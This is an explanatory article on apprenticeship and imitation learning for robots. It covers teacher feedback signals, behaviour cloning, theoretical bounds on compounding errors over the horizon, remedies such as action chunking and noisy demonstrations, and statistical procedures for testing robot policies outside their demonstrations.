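# Apprenticeship learning: training an agent from a human teacher's demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and what happens outside the teacher's experience

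## What a learner can get from a human teacher

In apprenticeship learning, a human teacher trains an artificial agent, the learner, by showing it how to do a task. The learner may be a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that plays a video game. In closely related methods, the teacher corrects the learner's attempts, rewards or punishes them, or picks the better of two. All these methods suit tasks that people can do, or can at least recognise when done well, but cannot easily write down as a program.

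*Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) compares a robot vacuum cleaner with a robot that has to clean a kitchen. The vacuum cleaner needs little more than a flat floor, so the same program works in most homes. The kitchen robot has to load the dishwasher, throw out waste and put clean things away in an unfamiliar room, under house rules such as keeping the red-handled knife out of the dishwasher because it would rust. Chernova and Thomaz think it is impossible to program all such knowledge in advance, so they want the owner, who is probably not a programmer, to teach the robot. But the owner cannot demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation either, so much of the research is about what a learner does where it had no guidance.

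### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A *state* is the situation at one step, including where the robot's arm is, whether the dishwasher door is open, and which dishes are still on the counter. An *action* is what the robot does next. The designer decides whether an action is as small as a torque on one joint or as large as "pick up the plate". Each action leads to a new state, often partly by chance, since a wet plate may slip. In this model, the probability of each new state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A real robot rarely has access to the full state because it relies on cameras and other sensors. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains that the same algorithms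 can run on these partial observations, possibly with some loss of performance.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. One attempt at loading the dishwasher produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The number of steps is the *horizon*, T. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second and takes two minutes to load the dishwasher has a horizon of 1,200.

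A *reward* is a number that measures how desirable a step was: perhaps +1 for each dish in the rack and −100 for a broken glass. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can. The usual quantity to maximise is the average, over the trajectories that the policy produces, of

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r(T−1)

where r(t) is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the robot has no reason to open the dishwasher door, because opening it earns nothing by itself. At γ = 0.9 a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12 per cent of its face value, and at γ = 0.99 for about 82 per cent. For a robot that acts ten times a second, twenty steps is two seconds, so the choice matters a good deal. Discounting also keeps the sum finite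 when a task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

All this assumes that somebody has written the reward function, but often nobody can. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and how often to change lanes. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state how much weight to give each factor. They therefore use a decision process without a reward function, written MDP\R, which keeps the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the starting states and the discount factor.

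The same difficulty arises in the kitchen, where someone writing a reward function would have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid scratching a pan. Success can also be hard to measure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, give the example of a robot that washes a cup. Software can compute the distance between gripper and cup from their positions, but it needs other evidence to tell whether the cup is clean. Without a reward function, the learner depends on the teacher for information about which behaviour is good.

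### Four signals from the teacher

A teacher can give the learner information in several forms. A *demonstration* is a recording of the states the teacher met and the actions the teacher took. A *correction* replaces something the learner did with something better. For example, the teacher might push a robot's arm towards the right slot, or name the right slot. *Evaluative feedback* is a positive or negative signal about what the learner has just done, such as a button press or a score from 1 to 10. In a *comparison*, the teacher picks the better of two attempts.

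The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) treats comparisons as a form of evaluative feedback rather than as a separate category, which is reasonable, since in both cases the teacher only judges. However, a score is useful only if the teacher keeps roughly the same standard from day to day, whereas a comparison only requires the teacher to judge which of two attempts is better.

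| Signal | What the teacher must be able to do | Main cost | States it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Perform the task, often by steering the robot | A performance for every example | Those the teacher reached |
| Correction | Notice an error and supply a better action | Close attention during the attempt, and knowledge of the remedy | Those the learner reached, and those on the corrected path |
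| Evaluative feedback | Tell good behaviour from bad | Many judgements, since each carries little information | Those the learner reached while the teacher watched |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two attempts | Watching two attempts for one judgement | Those in the attempts shown |

Recent household-robot projects give some idea of how much work demonstrations take. For *PAIR* (2026), a suite of household tasks, human operators recorded 340 demonstrations, made up of three complete performances of each task and 220 recordings of single steps. These add up to 5.7 hours of robot execution, or about a minute each, not counting the time spent putting objects back between recordings. The *Pixel* (2026) project, which built a mobile robot, collected more for each task by remote control: 133 demonstrations of vacuuming, 108 of fetching a snack from a drawer and 89 of hanging up a jacket. For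 some other tasks, it used sensors to record people doing the work themselves.

Researchers in a laboratory can record a hundred demonstrations of one chore, but people in an ordinary household may not have the patience. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) notes that collecting data in real homes is also expensive and slow, and risks exposing private information. It proposes a study in which people with no background in robotics or computer science would teach a robot household tasks over three visits, with automated training and feedback to help them. The study aims to find out what they still struggle with.

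The last column of the table matters most for a learner that has to work outside its teacher's experience. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate feedback on behaviour that the teacher has observed from feedback on behaviour that the teacher imagines. Scores and comparisons normally concern the learner's own attempts, so they cover states that the learner's policy produces. Demonstrations may not include those states. An owner who always loads the dishwasher neatly will never show the robot what to do with a plate stuck crosswise in the rack, but an owner who watches the robot load it may see this happen on the first evening. Corrections involve both observation and imagination, because the teacher sees the learner's mistake and has to imagine what should have followed.

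To keep this advantage of watching the learner, the teacher has to continue watching throughout training. As training changes the policy, the learner reaches different states, and earlier scores may concern situations it no longer gets into.

### Showing or judging

The first choice in any project is whether the teacher will demonstrate the task or judge the learner's attempts. Demonstration requires someone who can perform the task, while feedback requires only someone who can tell whether the learner is performing it well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the judging teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but is still useful. Demonstration is nearly impossible for some learners because their bodies are too unlike a human's for a person to control every joint. Even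 when a person can easily do a task by hand, such as stacking plates, doing it through a robot's gripper is a separate skill.

To judge an attempt, the teacher has to be able to see whether it succeeded. An owner who watches the robot rinse a cup from across the room cannot see whether the cup is clean. Judging specialised work, such as a repair or a piece of code, also requires much of the knowledge needed to do it. Metz and colleagues conclude that when only scarce experts can judge, a project should get as much information as possible from each response, for instance by letting the expert supply the right answer. When almost anyone can judge, simple signals that take little effort to give make more sense.

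Comparisons are popular because designers assume that people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either an absolute score. This may well be true, but Zhang and colleagues point out that watching two attempts can take more time and thought than watching one. Projects can also combine signals. It is common to start with demonstrations, which give the learner a rough idea of the whole task, and then use comparisons to refine the details.

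The best signal for training a learner seems to depend on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained learners in ten simulated environments on six kinds of feedback: the four in the table, and two in which the teacher describes which kinds of situation and action are good. The descriptive kinds generally did best, except on a simulated swimming task, where demonstrations did. Software with access to the true reward generated all of this feedback, so the experiment is evidence about how much a learner can learn from each signal, but not about how much effort each signal takes a person to give.

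### Turing's child machine and the name of the field

A teacher who gives only verdicts conveys little information, as Alan Turing (1950) explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, one of the earliest proposals to teach a machine from such verdicts. Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. Punishments and rewards would be part of the education. The builder would design the machine so that whatever happened shortly before a punishment became less likely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward became more likely. Turing had taught one "child machine" a few things this way, but thought the teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

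Turing added that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times. The same limit applies to the dishwasher. If only one of the rack's sixteen slots fits the large plate, a single demonstration shows the robot which one, but a robot that hears only "good" or "bad" after each slot it tries may need fifteen attempts to find out. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels beside the punishments and rewards, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

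Turing called this kind of learning "education", and later researchers have called it programming by demonstration, learning by showing and learning by watching, among many other names. The term "apprenticeship learning" can mean either the whole field or one approach within it. Abbeel and Ng define it as the task of learning from an expert, with imitation learning and learning from demonstration as synonyms. In the same paper, they also use the term for their own algorithm, which uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on that reward.

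### Two ways to leave the teacher's experience

A learner can end up in unfamiliar states for two quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

*Policy-induced shift* happens when the learner's own errors take it to states the teacher never visited. For example, if the gripper closes slightly off-centre and the plate tilts, the robot has to handle a tilted plate after being trained only on level ones.

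*Environment shift* happens when the world at deployment differs from the one in which the teacher demonstrated. For example, if a robot moves to a house with a different dishwasher, even a perfect copy of the teacher's behaviour may be wrong.

Corrections and feedback on the learner's own attempts help with policy-induced shift, because the teacher sees the robot's mistakes, such as tilting a plate. They prepare the robot for a new house only if someone also teaches it there, or in enough other houses that the new one is not very unfamiliar. Competent people left to themselves demonstrate the task going well, so demonstrations cover some of both problems only if the teacher deliberately shows how to recover from mistakes and works in more than one kitchen.

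## Copying demonstrations, and how small errors grow

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the teacher's action in each demonstrated state. It needs no reward function, and the learner does not have to practise the task during training. Its main weakness is policy-induced shift, in which the learner's errors lead it into unfamiliar states, where it is more likely to err again. Researchers have disagreed about how fast errors grow as tasks get longer, mostly because they make different assumptions about the task and the learner.

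### The procedure

1. Collect demonstrations. A hundred demonstrations of loading the dishwasher, at 1,200 steps each, give 120,000 pairs of state and action.
2. Choose a *policy class*, the set of policies that training can pick from. This is usually a neural network of a fixed shape, where each setting of the weights is one policy in the class.
3. Choose a *loss*, a number that measures how badly a policy predicts the teacher's action.
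4. Fit the policy. The training program goes through the pairs in small random batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.
5. Run the policy. At each step the robot observes the state and carries out the action that the policy picks, without the teacher.

The right loss depends on the kind of action, and Santana gives the two usual choices. For continuous actions, such as joint angles, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the teacher's. If the teacher turned a joint by 3 degrees and the policy predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. For a choice among separate options, such as the buttons of a game, the policy outputs a probability for each option, and the loss is the *logarithmic loss*, −ln π(a|s), where a is the option the teacher took. It is 0.11 if the policy gave the teacher's action a probability of 90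 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 4.6 at 1 per cent, so it penalises a policy heavily for treating the teacher's action as nearly impossible.

Minimizing squared error can fail when the teacher does the same task in different ways. If the teacher reaches around a glass sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, which goes through the glass. This is one reason many robotics groups now use policies that can represent several distinct ways of acting.

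Developers usually hold back some demonstrations and check how well the policy predicts the teacher's actions in them. A low error shows that the policy predicts well in states the teacher reached, but gives no direct information about the states the learner will reach by itself. Some errors are unavoidable, because the network may be too small, the demonstrations too few or the sensors noisy. Santana adds that human teachers hesitate and overshoot, and a faithful copy will too.

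### ALVINN, the van that learned to steer

One of the first systems trained in this way was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a modified Chevy van. The paper *ALVINN* describes a small three-layer neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction to drive. Pomerleau first trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, showing it each one 30 to 40 times.

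Later the network learned from a human driver. Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it could learn to control the van from the driver's responses in under five minutes. According to Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, it drove at up to 20 miles per hour on paved and unpaved single-lane roads and on multi-lane roads with and without painted lines. Barnes's lecture slides, *Introduction to Imitation Learning*, say that the network's input was a coarse image of 30 by 32 pixels and that it trained on about five minutes of data for each type of road.

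A competent driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so five minutes of good driving contain hardly any images of the road from the edge of the lane or examples of steering back. A network trained only on such driving would have little data on how to recover once it had drifted a metre to the right.

Pomerleau used software to make the missing examples. It shifted each camera image to show roughly what the camera would have seen if the van had been further left or right, and changed the recorded steering direction to one that would bring the van back to the middle. The network trained on these altered pairs and the originals, so it learned to recover from positions the driver had never been in.

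This worked because the geometry of road following is simple. A designer can calculate how the picture changes when the van moves sideways and which way to steer in response. No similar formula exists for what a robot sees when a plate has half slipped out of its gripper, or for how to catch the plate.

### The classical bound

To see how much a learner could lose if nobody teaches it to recover, suppose that each step of a task carries a penalty of 0 if it goes well and 1 if it goes badly. Suppose also that the teacher never incurs a penalty and always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the teacher's at any given step, measured in the states that the teacher visits.

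Until its first error, the learner does exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in states that the teacher visits. The probability that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε. From then on the measured error rate is no guide to its behaviour, so the bound has to allow for the worst case, in which every step from t to the end costs 1. That makes T − t + 1 steps, where T is the horizon. Adding up over all the steps at which the first error might come gives

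expected cost ≤ ε·T + ε·(T−1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T+1)/2 ≤ ε·T²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that behaviour cloning has a bound of this kind, which grows with the square of the horizon. They also found a three-state task that attains this rate of growth, so no proof from the same assumptions could give a slower-growing bound. Barnes contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning. A program that labels T unrelated photographs with error rate ε makes about ε·T mistakes, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next.

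A learner might have a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. If it can never recover, it loses the step of its first error and every step after it. The probability that step t is lost is therefore 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up over the 100 steps gives an average of about 37 lost steps. If each error affects only the step on which it happens, the average is 1.

| Error rate per step | Horizon | Average steps lost if the learner never recovers | Average steps lost if each error costs one step |
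|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 901 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 48 | 0.1 |

The quadratic growth is clearest at the lower error rate, where a learner that never recovers loses almost a hundred times as many steps on a task ten times as long. At 1 per cent the loss grows less steeply, from 37 steps to 901, only because a learner cannot lose more steps than the task has.

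The dishwasher robot has a horizon of 1,200 steps. If a dropped plate ruins the rest of the load, and the owner accepts an average loss of 1 per cent of the steps, the robot can make about one error in 60,000 steps, or one in every fifty loads. If it can correct every error within a step, it can make twelve errors per load for the same average loss. Most real errors fall between these two cases. The robot can straighten a crooked plate, for example, but it cannot mend a broken one. It also has to know how to straighten the plate, which is why later methods such as DAgger have the teacher label states the learner itself has reached.

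### Counting spoiled attempts instead of wrong steps

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question how much of it is inherent to the problem. They fix the number of demonstrations, rather than the error rate per step, and ask how much reward the learner loses as the task gets longer. They prove that, under certain conditions, when the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, the reward lost need not depend on the task's length.

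A learner that errs on 1 per cent of steps makes a hundred errors over a hundred attempts of a hundred steps each. There might be one error in every attempt, or all hundred might be in a single attempt that went wrong from the start. If errors are irreversible, the first pattern may spoil every attempt, while the second leaves 99 perfect. Both patterns have the same error rate per step, so a bound based on that rate has to allow for the worse one. Foster and colleagues instead count the attempts that contain any error.

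Demonstrations give direct evidence about how often a policy departs from the teacher. If a candidate policy would depart somewhere in one demonstration out of twenty, the chance that it agrees with the teacher throughout a hundred demonstrations is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This chance is the same whether each demonstration has 50 steps or 5,000, because a single disagreement anywhere rules the policy out.

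The logarithmic loss is the same test for policies that output probabilities. The sum of −ln π(a|s) over one demonstration measures how improbable the policy makes the teacher's whole sequence of actions. The environment's probabilities of moving from state to state are the same for every policy, so they do not affect how the policies rank. Minimising the loss therefore selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable.

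The rest of the proof has three steps. First, with n demonstrations, the distribution of the learner's attempts comes close to that of the teacher's. The squared Hellinger distance between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the horizon does not appear in the formula.

Next, if the teacher is deterministic, this distance limits the probability that the learner departs from the teacher at least once in an attempt. That probability is the same whether it is measured on the teacher's demonstrations or on the learner's own attempts, because the two are in the same states until they first disagree. This is how the proof avoids the penalty for moving from the teacher's states to the learner's.

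Finally, an attempt that contains a departure can lose at most R, the largest total reward available. With N policies in the class, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the result is

lost reward ≤ 8·R·ln(2N/δ) / n

For a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 5 per cent, the learner loses at most 14 per cent of R. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so Foster and colleagues also give versions of the bound that cover infinite classes by replacing ln N with other measures of complexity.

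### What the result needs

The policy class has to contain the teacher's policy, which is doubtful for a human teacher, who may remember things or notice things that the robot's sensors miss. Foster and colleagues show that the guarantee can still hold if some policy in the class is close enough to the teacher's, but only under a strict definition of "close". The dependence on the horizon can return under a looser definition based on the average error rate per step.

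The policy also has to share parameters across steps, as it does when one network runs at every step. If training had to find a separate policy for each step, ln N would grow in proportion to T, and the extra factor of T would return.

The total reward has to stay bounded as the task gets longer, as it does if the learner gets one reward for finishing. If the learner can earn up to 1 at every step, the maximum total reward R equals the horizon T, and the loss can grow in proportion to T, though not to T squared. The environment must also behave as it did during the demonstrations.

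These results assume a deterministic teacher. When the teacher's actions vary at random, the error falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. In the worst case, with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy again grows with the square of the horizon.

Counting mismatched actions gives a similar guarantee to the logarithmic loss if the class contains only deterministic policies and training finds one that matches every recorded action. In practice, training usually stops short of a perfect fit. Foster and colleagues show that counting mismatches then loses its guarantee, while the logarithmic loss keeps a slightly weaker one.

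### The experiments on Walker2d and BeamRider

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated tasks whose length they could change without making them harder. In Walker2d, the learner controls the joints of a stick figure to make it walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the learner sees the screen and picks one of nine actions to destroy enemies. The teachers were neural networks already trained by reinforcement learning. Each learner started from random weights but was a network of the same shape as its teacher, so its policy class contained the teacher's policy.

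Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the teacher's average total did not grow with the horizon. On Walker2d, the gap between learner and teacher hardly changed as the task got longer. On BeamRider, the gap shrank a little, and they suspect this is because longer demonstrations contain more data.

The results differed on two other tasks. When a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer strings of brackets seem to need a more complex policy. As evidence, they found that a measure of complexity based on the weights of the teacher's network also grew. In a simple driving game, both the gap and the complexity rose only slightly.

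The researchers designed these experiments to meet the theorem's main condition, so the results support the theorem where its conditions hold but are much weaker evidence about human teachers. They also do not show that the logarithmic loss mattered in practice, because squared error did about as well on both Walker2d and the driving game.

### When the learner cannot match the teacher exactly

A learner that chooses among nine buttons can press exactly the one the teacher would have pressed, but a learner that outputs a steering angle will be slightly off at almost every step. The probability that it departs from the teacher at least once in an attempt is then 1, so a guarantee based on counting the attempts with any departure shows only that the learner's loss is no greater than the maximum possible, which is true of any learner.

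Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems. A system is *stable* here if the effect of a push dies away exponentially, both when the teacher is in control and when the actions ignore the push. In their main theorem, the teacher's policy is also deterministic and smooth, so similar states get similar actions. Yet for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy of a simple kind, there is some such system where the error during execution grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. This growth starts from the small error that a good method can reach on the demonstrations. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200.

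The heart of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. The state of each consists of two numbers, x and y, that should return to zero. For one choice of the constants in the proof, they change like this if nobody acts:

System A: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y, next y = −0.75x

System B: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y, next y = 0

Both systems settle at zero when left alone. In the relevant demonstrations, x starts at zero, and the teacher keeps it there by subtracting 0.75y from it. The recordings from A and B look identical. The teacher would act differently in the two systems if x were not zero, but the recordings never include that case.

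The learner copies the subtraction, so y no longer affects x. Eventually a small fitting error pushes x away from zero, and the learner responds with some multiple a of x. The next x is then (1.5 + a)x in system A and (−0.875 + a)x in system B. The deviation shrinks in A only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in B only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the deviation by about 1.19 per step in either system, or nearly a thousand times over 40 steps. System A was stable on its own because x and y limited each other's growth, and the learner removed that interaction by copying the teacher correctly.

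A learner with a memory could do better by watching how x responds and working out which system it is in. A policy that switches abruptly between responses, or one whose randomness depends on the state, could also escape this trap. But some systems are unstable when left alone, like a pole balanced on end. For these, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method is safe in the worst case if it has only the teacher's ordinary demonstrations, and the error can double at every step until it reaches the ceiling. Inferring the teacher's reward function helps only if the learner can also try things out in the environment.

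Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on the system from their main proof. With plain behaviour cloning, error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while error in execution rose. A developer who watched only the held-out error would have thought training was going well. Random actions did worse than the trained policies at first but better in the end, because the errors they caused died away.

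The researchers constructed this worst case for a proof, and many real robots will tolerate errors better. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in error there up to 500 steps. But the theorem shows that a stable system and low held-out error do not guarantee that smooth behaviour cloning is safe.

### Predicting several actions at once

By 2025 many robotics groups were already using *action chunking*, in which the policy looks at the state, predicts the next several actions, and carries them all out before looking again. Engineers had various explanations for why it worked, such as that it encourages longer-range planning or copes better with pauses in the demonstrations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue that it also helps by stopping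 the learner from reacting to its own errors.

In the stable systems above, a robot can do better by looking less often. Deviations in these systems die away by themselves, but the learner keeps them growing by constantly responding to them in the wrong way. While a chunk is running, the learner does not respond to new deviations, so the system has time to settle.

The chunk has to be long enough. In system A, if x starts at 1 and y at 0 and nobody acts, x rises to about 1.7 after two steps, then falls to 0.6 after ten and 0.17 after sixteen. A learner that observed the state again after two steps would do so when the deviation was near its largest. Zhang and colleagues prove that the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. With chunks of that length, the error in execution is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations,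 whatever the horizon. The proof also requires that the policy would be stable in the system it implicitly predicts, but that prediction need not match the real system closely.

In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to hang up a tool. They trained policies on 100 demonstrations to predict chunks of different lengths, then varied how many of the predicted actions the arm carried out before taking a new observation. Carrying out slightly more actions at a time greatly raised the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. So the benefit of chunking does not come only from learning to predict further ahead.

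The arm suits this method because the policy's actions are target positions. A fast low-level controller moves the arm to each target and corrects small deviations on the way, so the system the policy controls is stable. Plain action chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that has no such controller. Long chunks also delay the robot's response to changes. If someone moves the plate while the robot is halfway through a chunk, the robot will not react until the chunk ends.

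### Adding noise to the demonstrations

If a system is unstable when left alone, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple way to do this. At each step, software records the action the teacher chooses, then adds a small random disturbance to it before the robot carries it out. The disturbance pushes the robot slightly off course, so the next recorded pair shows how the teacher responds from there. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, this method produces examples of recovery, but the correct response comes from the teacher instead of a calculation.

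The recorded action should be the one the teacher intended, without the added disturbance. On HalfCheetah, a learner trained on the disturbed actions copied the noise and failed badly at high noise levels, whereas the same disturbances with clean recordings improved its performance. Zhang and colleagues also keep some demonstrations free of noise, because disturbances make the robot drift away from the teacher's normal path, and a learner trained only on disturbed demonstrations may not learn that path accurately.

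If random noise disturbs half the demonstrations, the error in execution is provably at most proportional to the horizon times the error on the demonstrations. This requires that the system be stable under the teacher's control, though not necessarily when left alone, that the policies and the system be smooth, and that the noise not be too large. Random noise is enough because the system amplifies disturbances in the same directions in which it amplifies errors, so the learner sees the most examples where it most needs them.

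On HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as methods that query the teacher repeatedly, including DAgger. The teachers in these experiments were trained networks, which respond instantly and never tire. A person steering a robot arm through random jolts might respond late or clumsily, and the learner would copy those errors too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

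### How the results fit together

The claims about the horizon range from no effect to exponential growth, but they are about different situations.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with the horizon T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed rate of mismatched actions in the teacher's states; errors may be irreversible | Up to T² |
| Foster and colleagues | Fixed number of demonstrations; deterministic teacher in the policy class; shared parameters | None if total reward is bounded; up to T if every step can earn 1 |
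| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; ordinary demonstrations; smooth, simple policy, or any policy if the system is unstable | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
| Zhang and colleagues, action chunking | Continuous actions; system stable when left alone; long enough chunks | None, relative to the error on the demonstrations |
| Zhang and colleagues, added noise | Continuous actions; smooth system, stable under the teacher; some disturbed demonstrations | At most T, relative to the error on the demonstrations |

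Exponential growth is compatible with the quadratic bound because the two results measure error differently. Ross and Bagnell's ε is how often the learner's action differs from the teacher's by any amount. With continuous actions, ε is close to 1, so the bound is about T², which is more than the learner could lose. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the distance between the learner's action and the teacher's, which can start tiny and still grow exponentially.

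Foster and colleagues rely on the learner matching the teacher's actions exactly, which it can do when choosing a game button or the next word of a text, but not when setting a joint angle. The lower bound for stable systems covers only simple policies, and action chunking is not one of them because a chunked policy acts on an old observation. The bound for unstable systems assumes ordinary demonstrations, so it does not apply when noise is added.

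Action chunking is therefore a sensible first remedy for a robot arm that takes target positions, since it needs no new data. For a machine that has to balance, the teacher should demonstrate recoveries, with or without artificial noise. None of the guarantees in the table covers environment shift.

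## Testing the learner outside the demonstrations and finding why it fails

Held-out demonstrations cover only states the teacher visited, so developers also have to let the policy perform the whole task by itself many times, including under conditions that differ from the demonstrations. When it fails, they need to know why, because more demonstrations help with only some causes of failure.

### What held-out demonstrations leave out

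*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares four kinds of policy trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. A low-cost robot arm had to pick out a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. The kind of policy with the lowest error on 25 held-out demonstrations succeeded in only 3 of its 110 runs on the real arm. In 96 per cent of those runs, the arm never left its resting position.

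Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the teacher always moved. Each recording also began with a short pause, when a policy that stayed still matched the teacher perfectly. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data and retrained the policies, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The held-out error did not predict this improvement.

Cowling measured error over longer stretches of predicted action for some policies than for others, which explains part of the mismatch between error and success. But two kinds of policy with the same stretch length and almost the same error after 200 demonstrations succeeded in 38 and 73 per cent of runs. In runs where the arm moved, they succeeded 71 and 73 per cent of the time. So held-out error was fairly informative about how these policies performed once the arm moved, at least for this one task on one arm.

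Averaging the error over a whole demonstration can also hide mistakes at the moments that require precision. A robot moving a bottle must place its gripper precisely to grasp it, but can then carry it along many different paths. Carrying takes up much of the recording, and every harmless difference from the teacher's path counts as error. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI model mark the short stretches where precision matters. They measured the error only in those stretches, after allowing for small differences in timing.

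Across 27 policies in simulation, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 means that lower error always goes with higher success. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary average ranked them almost exactly backwards. Huang and colleagues still regard real runs as the standard and offer their measure as an easier way to compare policies between tests.

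### A test procedure

1. Before testing, write down what counts as success and how long the learner has.
2. Run the complete task in familiar conditions, with the learner choosing every action.
3. Disturb the learner deliberately. Start the arm a few centimetres off, or tilt a plate in its gripper, so that the test includes states the teacher never visited.
4. Change the objects, the lighting, the camera position or the room, one at a time if possible, and repeat the runs.
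5. Count every failure, and note the step at which each run first went wrong.

*GenPA* (2026) describes a typical test, in which a robot had to unplug a connector and insert it into another port within 50 seconds without dropping it. The gripper started up to 5 centimetres from its normal position along each axis. The researchers ran 50 trials in the normal scene, 50 with clutter such as a game controller on the table, and 50 with the room lights off and the scene lit only by a phone's LED.

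Measuring the effect of a change requires keeping everything else the same. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, uses pairs of routes that have the same location and traffic and differ only in the change being tested. With real robots, the people running the test can also bias the results, for instance by arranging the objects in a way that helps the policy they prefer.

The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team took several precautions against this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The testers did not know which policy they were running, the policies ran in random order, and an image overlaid on the camera view helped the testers restore the same starting scene. Other staff then checked about 27 per cent of the runs and disagreed with the recorded result in 2.3 per cent of those.

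### How many runs are enough

Suppose the dishwasher robot completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and it would be smaller at any higher failure rate. The developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/n, so for 30 runs it is about 10 per cent. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

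This limit applies only to the conditions tested, so 300 loads in one kitchen are not evidence of a 1 per cent failure rate in another. The runs also have to be independent samples of those conditions, and 300 runs with the same plates in the same places are close to a single run repeated.

The limit also does not apply to a retrained policy. *Hand2Robot* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one trained policy cannot replace repeated training. Cowling trained one kind of policy four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four policies started the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten runs, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1 per cent.

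Comparing conditions takes many runs too. A policy that succeeds in 40 of 50 runs could have a true success rate from about 67 to 89 per cent, so 50 runs in each kitchen would be enough to detect a large drop but could easily be too few to detect a small one. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) compared two policies on five tasks, in one familiar condition and four changed ones, with 30 physical trials for each combination, or 1,500 in total.

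### Results under changed conditions

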